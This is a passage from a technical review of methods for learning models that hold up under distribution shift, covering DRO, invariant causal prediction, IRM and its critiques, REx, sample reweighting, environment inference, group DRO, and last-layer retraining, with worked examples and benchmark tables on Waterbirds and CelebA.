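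The paper tests these rules on a retailer who orders two products before knowing the demand. When only the size of the shift was known, DRO had lower losses overall across 500 random directions than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. When the direction was known, the results depended on which product's demand rose, because both robust methods tend to order more of the product whose shortages cost more. If demand rose mainly for that product and the guessed size was far too small, both did better than ERM, and robust satisficing could do better than DRO. If demand rose mainly for the other product, the extra stock was of the wrong product, and large guesses made both methods worse than ERM.

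These tests used a narrower uncertainty set than the theory does, containing only normal distributions with the original covariance and a different mean. With an unrestricted ball and unsquared distance, DRO gives the same answer as ERM for this loss, so the radius would have had no effect. The improvement over ERM therefore depended on the shape of the set as well as its size.

The cost of overprotection also mattered in a second test, in which ten shops could place expensive emergency orders and demand rose in a known direction. When stocking up in advance was cheap and the guess was too large, DRO overstocked and cost much more than ERM or robust satisficing. When advance stock was expensive, DRO ordered more cautiously and could cost less than robust satisficing.

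In the worked example, knowing the direction of the shift helps more than knowing its size. If we know only that the shift to k = −1 has size 8, we get the zero predictor. But we can protect S if we know only that V will move and S will not, and any radius of at least 1 then gives the stable predictor.

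## Learning relations that hold across environments

SAL uses differences between environments to decide which features to protect, but these differences can also be used to test directly whether a relation holds across environments. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) bases such a test on a link between stability and causation. If nothing interferes with the process that produces Y from its direct causes, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same across environments, however much the other variables change. The relation between Y and its effects can change. In the worked example, S is a cause of Y and V is an effect, so a change in k leaves Y = S + ε intact but alters what V indicates about Y.

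Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the inputs in turn, including the empty one.
2. Regress Y on the subset, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals are the same in every environment.
3. Return only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, the output includes no variables outside that set. The procedure therefore avoids false causes with at least 95% probability, provided that the true causes satisfy the model.

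The procedure has to be cautious to give this guarantee. In the worked example with k = 1 and k = −1, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the procedure returns nothing. If S also varied more widely in one environment, Y would too. The empty subset would then fail, and the procedure would return S.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is slow, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. It also makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation Φ, a function that turns the inputs into new features. IRM requires a single classifier w to be the best one for these features in every environment:

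minimise over Φ and w: Σ L_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising L_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

L_e is again the average loss in environment e. For squared loss, the constraint means that E[Y|Φ(X)] is the same across environments at every value of Φ(X) they share. The amount of noise in Y may differ between environments, which invariant causal prediction doesn't allow.

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve. One could instead penalise the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty behaves badly. If Φ multiplies V by a small number c, the best coefficient on the result grows like 1/c, and the penalty jumps at c = 0, exactly where V disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the jump by fixing w at 1 and penalising the slope of the loss there. Their practical version, IRMv1, is

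minimise over Φ: Σ { L_e(Φ) + γ · [slope of L_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]² }

Φ is now the whole predictor, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With squared loss, the slope is 2E[(Φ − Y)Φ], which is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not improve the fit.

In the worked example, the ERM predictor (S + V)/2 passes this test at k = 1. It fails at k = −1, where the best factor is −1 and the slope is therefore far from zero. The predictor S passes at every k because its best factor is always 1.

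Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on the original Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
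| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a model trained without colour. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the comparison with ERM was uneven, because the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and ERM's settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran both methods with 100 random choices of settings and squared loss, IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But choosing the IRM model that best met its training objective would have given a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

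### Equalising the losses instead

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* proposes a condition on the losses rather than on the classifier. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimises

Σ L_e + β · (variance of L_e across environments)

When β = 0, this is ERM with the loss averaged separately in each environment, and a very large β forces the losses to be nearly equal across environments.

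The name "extrapolation" comes from a second version of REx. Minimising the highest loss among the environments protects against any mixture of them, and Arjovsky and colleagues show that the solution is also a stationary point of ERM on some such mixture. This version of REx also allows negative weights, which a mixture cannot have. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, it minimises a weighted sum of the losses, with a weight of 2 on the higher loss and −1 on the lower.

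Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, found that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They replaced the variance in its penalty with the square root of the variance and derived a rule for tuning the penalty's strength. With two environments, the square root is half the gap between the losses, so the new penalty is SAL's loss-gap term applied directly to the model.

REx favours equal losses across environments, whereas IRM requires the same classifier to be best in all of them. If Y is noisier in one environment, S still passes IRM's test, but its losses differ and REx penalises it. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) summarises the argument by REx's developers that REx has an advantage under covariate shift. If only P(X) changes, E[Y|X] is the same everywhere, so the full set of inputs passes IRM's ideal test. IRM then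 provides no reason to even out performance across environments, but REx does.

### How many environments are enough

In the worked example with k = 1 and k = −1, only two linear predictors, S and zero, pass IRM's test in both environments. Zero has the higher loss, so IRM returns S.

With k = 1 and k = 0.9, −0.28S + 0.68V also satisfies the practical condition. All the variables are normal, so E[Y|Φ] is linear and this predictor satisfies the ideal condition too. Its average error over the two environments is exactly 1, the same as for S, so the two predictors tie on the IRM objective. At k = −1, the error of −0.28S + 0.68V is 7.1.

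As β grows, V-REx approaches 0.72S + 0.68V rather than producing a tie. This is the earlier example of a predictor that relies heavily on V but has no loss gap, and its training loss is lower than that of S. A third environment with a different k would rule out both predictors that rely on V.

This agrees with the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear models. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, the theorem requires at least d − r + d/r environments that differ in suitably varied ways. Here d = 2 and r = 1, so it requires three environments. They concede that this requirement is pessimistic for large models, but in their experiments two environments were often enough.

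*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for the number of environments IRM needs in one classification problem. The label is 1 or −1, and the inputs combine stable features with d unstable ones. The features are normally distributed around means that change sign with the label, and the means of the unstable features also differ between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of the features, IRM recovers the best stable predictor when there are more than d environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features passes IRM's test and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor.

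Unstable features can combine into one that IRM treats as stable. Suppose two unstable features each have variance 1, and their means for positive examples are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has mean 3 in both environments, so the best coefficient on it is the same and IRM treats it as stable. In a third environment with means of −2 and −1, the sum would point to the wrong label. Each additional environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and a solution remains until there are more equations than unstable features. Few datasets have enough environments to rule out these combinations in photographs, which may have thousands of unstable features.

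More environments may not solve the problem when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training environments and switches to the ERM solution elsewhere. With 1,000 unstable features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training example in a trillion, so its penalty is almost zero. But in a test environment far enough from the training environments, it gives the ERM answer on nearly every example, and it gets almost all of them wrong if the unstable correlations have reversed strongly enough. The same construction applies to V-REx and similar methods.

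This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. To reach that solution, a network would have to learn a boundary around each training environment, and Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap. Still, the proof means that a general guarantee for distant environments can't rest on a low training objective alone and needs some further assumption about the representation.

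### Where the practical penalty departs from the ideal

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss, a weaker test than requiring E[Y|Φ] to match across environments for every value of Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether the weaker test could accept unstable predictors. Kamath and colleagues show that it can, using a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The "digit" matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The "colour" matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

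| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the rescaling test, the predictor relies on colour even more than it does under ERM. When digit and colour both point to the positive class, it outputs 0.96. When only the digit does, it outputs 0.29, although the correct average label for that case is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. IRM is supposed to exclude this mismatch. But the predictor's output is slightly too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the single equation the test checks. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all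 of them.

The damage was smaller in trained networks. When Kamath and colleagues built the corresponding image dataset, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, but the two had about the same test loss.

Limited data causes a separate problem because even a perfectly stable relation has a slightly different estimated strength in each sample, so no useful predictor passes the test exactly. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point. With an infinitely strong penalty, the solution became the zero predictor. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to discourage the use of unstable features but weak enough to allow for sampling error, and they know of no principled way to choose it. IRM improved sharply in the SAL experiments after the range of penalties was changed, which is consistent with this.

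The ideal version of IRM can also select a worse predictor when more than one stable predictor exists. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs each have a fixed relation to the label, but one gives losses that vary with the environment. IRM selects that input if it gives a lower loss in the training environments. The harm in this example is slight, with a worst loss of about 0.50 instead of 0.47.

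### Replies and repairs

Kamath and colleagues partly answer these criticisms themselves. If the inputs take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of some underlying parameter, ideal IRM identifies the stable predictors from almost any two environments. The two-bit example meets this condition, so the failure there is due to the rescaling test, and a better test could in principle avoid it.

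Other researchers have changed the objective or the way it is optimised:

- Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. This addresses their own example, in which an unstable input survives because the stable one already predicts the label perfectly.
- Bayesian IRM addresses overfitting, which can make IRM's penalty vanish just as it does the REx penalty. The method averages over plausible classifiers instead of relying on one.
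- Pareto IRM treats average loss and stability as competing goals, and adjusts the balance between them during training.
- *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tackles the lack of a guarantee for nonlinear models. It tries to recover the hidden variables behind the inputs, and then looks for the direct causes of the target among them.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the principle to data without target labels, but a few environments may still leave many unstable combinations undetected. ERM also remains hard to beat in practice, as the DomainBed comparison of such methods showed.

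### Removing dependence by reweighting

Stable learning takes a different approach and needs data from only one environment. Kuang, Cui, Athey and colleagues introduced it in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (2018), and later versions by Kuang, Shen and others follow the same outline:

1. Give every training example a non-negative weight, with an average of 1.
2. Adjust the weights until the features no longer depend on one another in the weighted data. A common objective is the sum of the squared weighted covariances over all pairs of features, plus a penalty on extreme weights.
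3. Fit the predictor by minimising the weighted average loss.

The method is useful when the model has the wrong form. Suppose S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = S + S², but the model is linear. An unstable feature V, which is 0 or 1, has no effect on Y but tends to be 1 when S² is 1. The 300 training examples fall into the following groups, with weights that make V independent of S.

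| Group | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| S = −1 or 1, V = 1 | 160 | 0.75 |
| S = −1 or 1, V = 0 | 40 | 2 |
| S = 0, V = 1 | 20 | 3 |
| S = 0, V = 0 | 80 | 0.5 |

Ordinary least squares gives 1/3 + S + (5/9)V, using V as a substitute for the missing S² term. Its error is 0.15 in training but rises to 0.46 if the link between V and S² reverses. In the weighted data, V carries no information about S², so weighted least squares gives 2/3 + S. Its error is 0.22 both in training and after the reversal.

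S and V are already uncorrelated in this example, because S = −1 and S = 1 cancel out. A method that removed only linear correlation would therefore leave every weight at 1. StableNet, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this problem for image networks. It passes each learned feature through several random cosine functions and chooses sample weights that reduce the covariances between the results, which also reduces many nonlinear forms of dependence. Training alternates between updating the sample weights and updating the network. Because a single batch contains too few images to estimate dependence well, StableNet keeps a running summary of features and weights from earlier batches.

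Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. A standard measure of precision is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the table, V matches S² in 80% of the 300 examples, and the effective sample size is 200. If V matched S² in 95% of them, the effective sample size would be 63, and at 99% it would be 13. If it always matched, no weights could separate the two. Stable learning is therefore least precise when the spurious correlation is strongest. With many features, some combinations will be rare or missing even in a large dataset.

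Liu and colleagues argue, more basically, that stable learning handles only covariate shift and fails when an unstable feature is an effect of the target. The worked example supports this. The weights depend only on S and V, so they change how often each pair of inputs occurs but not the average Y for that pair. At k = 1 that average is (S + V)/2, which a linear model can represent exactly. Weighted least squares therefore returns the same predictor as ERM, with the same error of 3.5 at k = −1. The weights that make S and V independent also have infinite variance here, so a few extreme examples would dominate any real sample.

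### Inferring environments

When a dataset has no environment labels, one option is to split it into environments by a recorded variable. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the target doesn't affect that variable, directly or through other variables. The date of admission to hospital would qualify if the target is a patient's later recovery. Splitting by date doesn't change the distribution of recovery given its direct causes. The split may still be useless if the other relations don't change over time.

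Splitting data into environments by anything that depends on the target can destroy a stable relation. In the worked example, suppose one environment contains the examples with Y above S, and the other contains the rest. The average Y for a given S is then S + 0.8 in the first and S − 0.8 in the second, so the split alone makes S look unstable.

Algorithms that infer environments usually do use the target, so they need another way to avoid this mistake. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) starts with a model trained by ERM. It divides the examples into two environments so that this model violates IRM's condition as much as possible, then trains a new model with IRM. On Colored MNIST, the ERM model relies on colour, so the split tends to separate images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. IRM then discards colour because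 it predicts opposite labels in the two environments.

The procedure assumes that ERM relies mainly on the unstable feature. If the digit's shape were the stronger signal, ERM would rely on shape, and the procedure would split the images by whether their shape matched the label. IRM would then favour discarding shape and keeping colour.

Heterogeneous risk minimisation alternates between grouping the examples by how the features currently classed as unstable relate to the target, and using these groups as environments to update the division into stable and unstable features. It assumes that the pooled data mix several relations and that the mixture can be detected from the unstable features. If all the data in the worked example came from k = 1, there would be no mixture to find.

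Pooled data alone isn't enough to identify which feature is stable. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each match a balanced binary label 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of each other. The data could come from two equally large hospitals in which X₁ always matches 80% of the time, while X₂ matches 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The roles of X₁ and X₂ could also be reversed. Both cases produce the same pooled distribution, so no algorithm could tell them apart without further information or an assumption about which feature is more likely to change.

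### What a stable predictor gives up

A stable predictor can lose some accuracy, as the worked example and the bicycle data showed. Subbaswamy and colleagues analyse this trade-off with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. They mark an arrow as unstable if the relation it represents can change between environments. A path between Y and the inputs is open if the inputs carry information about Y along it. A prediction is stable if the process that generates Y is stable and no open path includes an unstable arrow. In the worked example, the arrow from Y to V is unstable. Using V as an input opens a path through that arrow, while a predictor that uses S alone relies only on the stable arrow from S to Y.

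How much accuracy the stable predictor loses depends partly on how precisely one can remove the unstable arrows. Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so:

- Leaving out inputs is the simplest, but it often removes stable information too. In their chest X-ray example, it leaves only the overall frequency of pneumonia.
- Treating a variable as if someone had set its value removes every arrow into it. If we treat the style of the X-ray this way, the link with the unrecorded hospital department disappears, and the X-ray itself becomes usable.
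- Calculating what a variable would have been under different conditions can remove a single arrow and leave the others in place.

The last two require knowledge of the causal diagram, and the available data may not be enough to estimate the result. Invariant causal prediction and the reweighting method of Kuang and colleagues can only choose among inputs.

The loss also depends on how strong the unstable relation is. For linear models with normal variables, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the stable predictor's error is the same in every environment. The best predictor for a known environment has the same error if the unstable relation is absent there, and its error approaches zero as the relation strengthens. In the worked example, the stable predictor's error is 1 and the best predictor's error is 1/(1 + k²).

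We don't know k in advance, but we may have some idea of its likely range. If k varies around its training value of 1 with standard deviation σ, the ERM predictor has an average error of (1 + σ²)/2, which is below the stable predictor's error of 1 when σ is less than 1. The linear predictor with the lowest average error gives V a coefficient of 1/(2 + 2σ²) and S the rest. At σ = 1 this is 0.75S + 0.25V, with an average error of 0.75. However uncertain k is, including a little of V lowers the average error, because the correlation is more likely to be positive than negative. But at k = −1, the error of 0.75S + 0.25V is almost 1.9.

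Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulation with a different causal diagram, where the unstable coefficient was 5 in training. The predictor that used every input was better on average until the standard deviation of that coefficient reached about 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher than the stable predictor's at every standard deviation they tried. They also tested a procedure that starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable inputs back whenever this lowers the expected error. This procedure had the same worst-case error as the predictor that used every input until the standard deviation reached about 3.3.

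## Raising accuracy on the worst-performing group

Sometimes the user already suspects which correlation will fail. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, the background might mislead a classifier, so the user can label each image with its background as well as the type of bird. Each combination of bird and background is then a group, and training can directly target whichever group has the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy, called worst-group accuracy, is the standard measure of success.

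Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for such tests. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

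| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives these four sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups. The table follows the construction that Sagawa and colleagues describe.

A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every image in the two smallest groups. The validation and test sets divide each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so that these groups are large enough to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average accuracy, so the average can be high even when accuracy is very low for waterbirds on land.

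### Group DRO

The groups also define an uncertainty set. Hu and colleagues had restricted the reweighting in DRO to whole groups, within a limited radius. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, drops the radius and allows any mixture of the groups:

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g · (average loss on group g)

The weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. Because the sum is linear in q, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective equals the highest group loss.

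Switching all the weight to the current worst group at every step makes training unstable. The algorithm therefore shifts the weights gradually:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on θ, scaled by q_g.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 1. The update gives 0.5 · e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 · e^1.2 = 1.66, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.12 and 0.88. Only the difference between the losses matters, because adding the same amount to both cancels out in the rescaling. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged solution shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. Training takes less than 5% longer than ERM.

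Suppose the groups are two environments from the worked example, k = 1 and k = −1. Group DRO then returns the stable predictor S even if only 10% of the data come from k = −1, because the size of a group doesn't affect its average loss. But if the groups have k = 1 and k = 0.9, group DRO returns about 0.55S + 0.50V, which is the least-squares predictor for k = 0.9 and has an error of 3.4 at k = −1. Group DRO protects against changes in how common the groups are, but not against conditions that none of the groups contain.

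Fixed group weights can't always match the results of group DRO. With convex losses, suitable weights exist, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. Neural network losses aren't convex, so suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

### Why large networks need regularisation

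Like the REx penalty, group DRO has little effect once a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. The network may have memorised the 56 images of waterbirds on land and still classify new ones by their background.

The remedy in the original experiments was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. These results date from 2019 and were obtained with ResNet-50, a standard image network. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the training photographs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

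| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. Group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but not at all on CelebA. Regularisation made ERM worse because a network that can't fit all the training data fails on the smallest groups first. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

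The right kind of regularisation depended on the task. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, stronger penalties didn't help, but early stopping gave group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 1.0 for the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

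The groups don't have to be exactly right. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above ERM's 37.8%.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to make the groups equally common in training, either by sampling the small ones more often or by discarding examples from the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues tried sampling the small groups more often, with regularisation tuned for each method. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). The network seemed to fit the rare group at the expense of others.

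Later results were more favourable to balancing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched the best specialised methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models and much less during training. Balancing classes is therefore attractive when few examples have group labels, since it needs only class labels.

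Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves only 224 of the 4,795. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, when the data have heavy tails, so that extreme examples are fairly common. Intuitively, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group. Removing examples changes the boundary, but reweighting them wouldn't, because the boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie and not on how much they count. This may also explain why discarding data can work in networks that fit their training set perfectly, where reweighting has little effect.

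### Retraining only the last layer

Most of a network's layers turn an image into a set of features, and the last layer combines these features into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues investigated whether a network's reliance on the background comes from the features or from the last layer. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

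| Share of training birds on the matching background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey test images. The other networks scored nearly as high, even the one trained without any birds on the wrong background. They had features for recognising the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background features.

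Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains the whole network by ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common. The refit is an ordinary logistic regression and takes little computing time. They found that held-out examples work much better for this step than examples the network has already trained on.

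Refitting the last layer fails if the features contain too little information about the stable part of the input. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed an easily recognised digit and whose bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Refitting still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than the digit.

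A network may also detect a feature in its early layers and discard it before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore select features from all layers before retraining the classifier. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Training without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the errors of a first model instead. It trains that model by ERM with regularisation, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The regularisation is necessary because a model that fitted every training example would leave no errors to use.

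The errors are useful because a model that relies on the background tends to misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds. Suppose the first model misclassifies half of the 240 Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds, but only 60 of the other 4,555. If each misclassified image then counts 20 times, the mismatched images make up 31% of the total weight instead of 5%. Like inferring environments, this method assumes the first model relies mainly on the unstable feature.

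The next table lists the labels each method needs and its worst-group accuracy. The figures for group balancing come from Sagawa and colleagues' test of equal sampling, and the others come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
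| ERM | No | No | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | For a small balanced set | Yes | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Group balancing | Yes | Yes | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 89.3% |

Here, the balanced set for last-layer retraining came from the training data, which puts the method at a disadvantage. If the set comes from the validation data instead, the training data need no group labels.

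Newer methods that don't use group labels for the training data are nearly as accurate on the worst-performing group as methods that do. SSA (Nam and colleagues, 2022) uses a small set of group-labelled examples to predict the groups of the rest, then applies group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy in the same comparison was 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) infer environments while the network is still learning. They compute a margin for each training example, which measures how much closer its features are to the average features of its own class than to those of the nearest other class. Examples with margins below the median form one environment and the rest form the other, and the network then trains with an invariance penalty. The low-margin half should contain most of the examples that contradict the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds,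 that half has about 2,400 images, so even if it contained all 240 images with mismatched backgrounds, they would make up only 10% of it. But the other half would then have none, and an invariance penalty can use this difference.

The method also saves several versions of the network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. It compares them after refitting because a version that does badly with its original last layer may have the best features. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. However, the main comparison took its baseline figures from other papers with their own training procedures, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

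Wrong labels are a problem for any method that looks for examples with high losses. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 455 of the images with matching backgrounds would be mislabelled, nearly twice as many as there are images with mismatched backgrounds. Many of the mislabelled images would also have high losses, so Just Train Twice would give them extra weight.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) weight training examples without using their losses. They build a reference distribution from validation examples with correct labels and known groups, giving most of the weight to minority groups. For each class, they then calculate how to transport the training data to this reference over the least total distance, measured between the features of a pretrained network. The solution gives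 each training example a score f, which measures how much the total distance would rise if that example had more weight. Each example's new weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), so with τ = 1 an example with a score of 0 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 2. They then train once on the reweighted data in the ordinary way. Unlike Wasserstein DRO, this method uses transport to bring the training data closer to a desired distribution.

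Jo and colleagues report the highest worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, with a larger lead when some labels are wrong, including when the errors are concentrated in minority groups. The weights still depend on the features. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird has the same background as the waterbirds on land in the reference, so it can receive a high weight unless the features distinguish landbirds from waterbirds well.

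### Shifts within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group has the same distribution in training and in use, which is doubtful for a group with only 56 training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* (October 2025) therefore uses a hierarchical uncertainty set that also lets each example move by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in its group. This set outperformed plain Wasserstein DRO. On Waterbirds, it lets a waterbird on land move about eight times as far as a landbird on land. The method measures distance between features in the network's last hidden layer, where a small move is more likely to correspond to a meaningful change than a small move in pixel values.

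Training follows group DRO, except that before each update of the group weights, the algorithm changes the features to increase the loss, within this limit.

In the altered version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training images and all seabirds in the test images. In the altered CelebA data, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training images, but all of them did in the test images.

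| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.2% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 89.2% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 80.7% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 50.3% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The 12-point gain on the shifted CelebA data is substantial, although even the hierarchical set scored 18 points lower there than on the original data. Gains on the original data were small. Known groups alone gave little protection against a change as ordinary as a pair of glasses.

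Group DRO did better on the shifted Waterbirds data than on the original because the dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. After the researchers corrected these labels, worst-group accuracy on the original split rose to 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for the hierarchical set. The correction raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, far more than the 0.4-point gap between group DRO and last-layer retraining on the uncorrected data. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

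### When minority examples are scarce

Most of these methods choose their settings using a validation set with many minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues point out that their balanced validation set is unusual, and that a skewed one would make tuning noisier. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. For a model with a true accuracy of 90% on that group, the accuracy estimate would then have a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

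Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explainable AI, which identifies the parts of an image that influence a prediction. They tested the methods under these harder conditions, using small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations and keeping the same correlations in the validation data.

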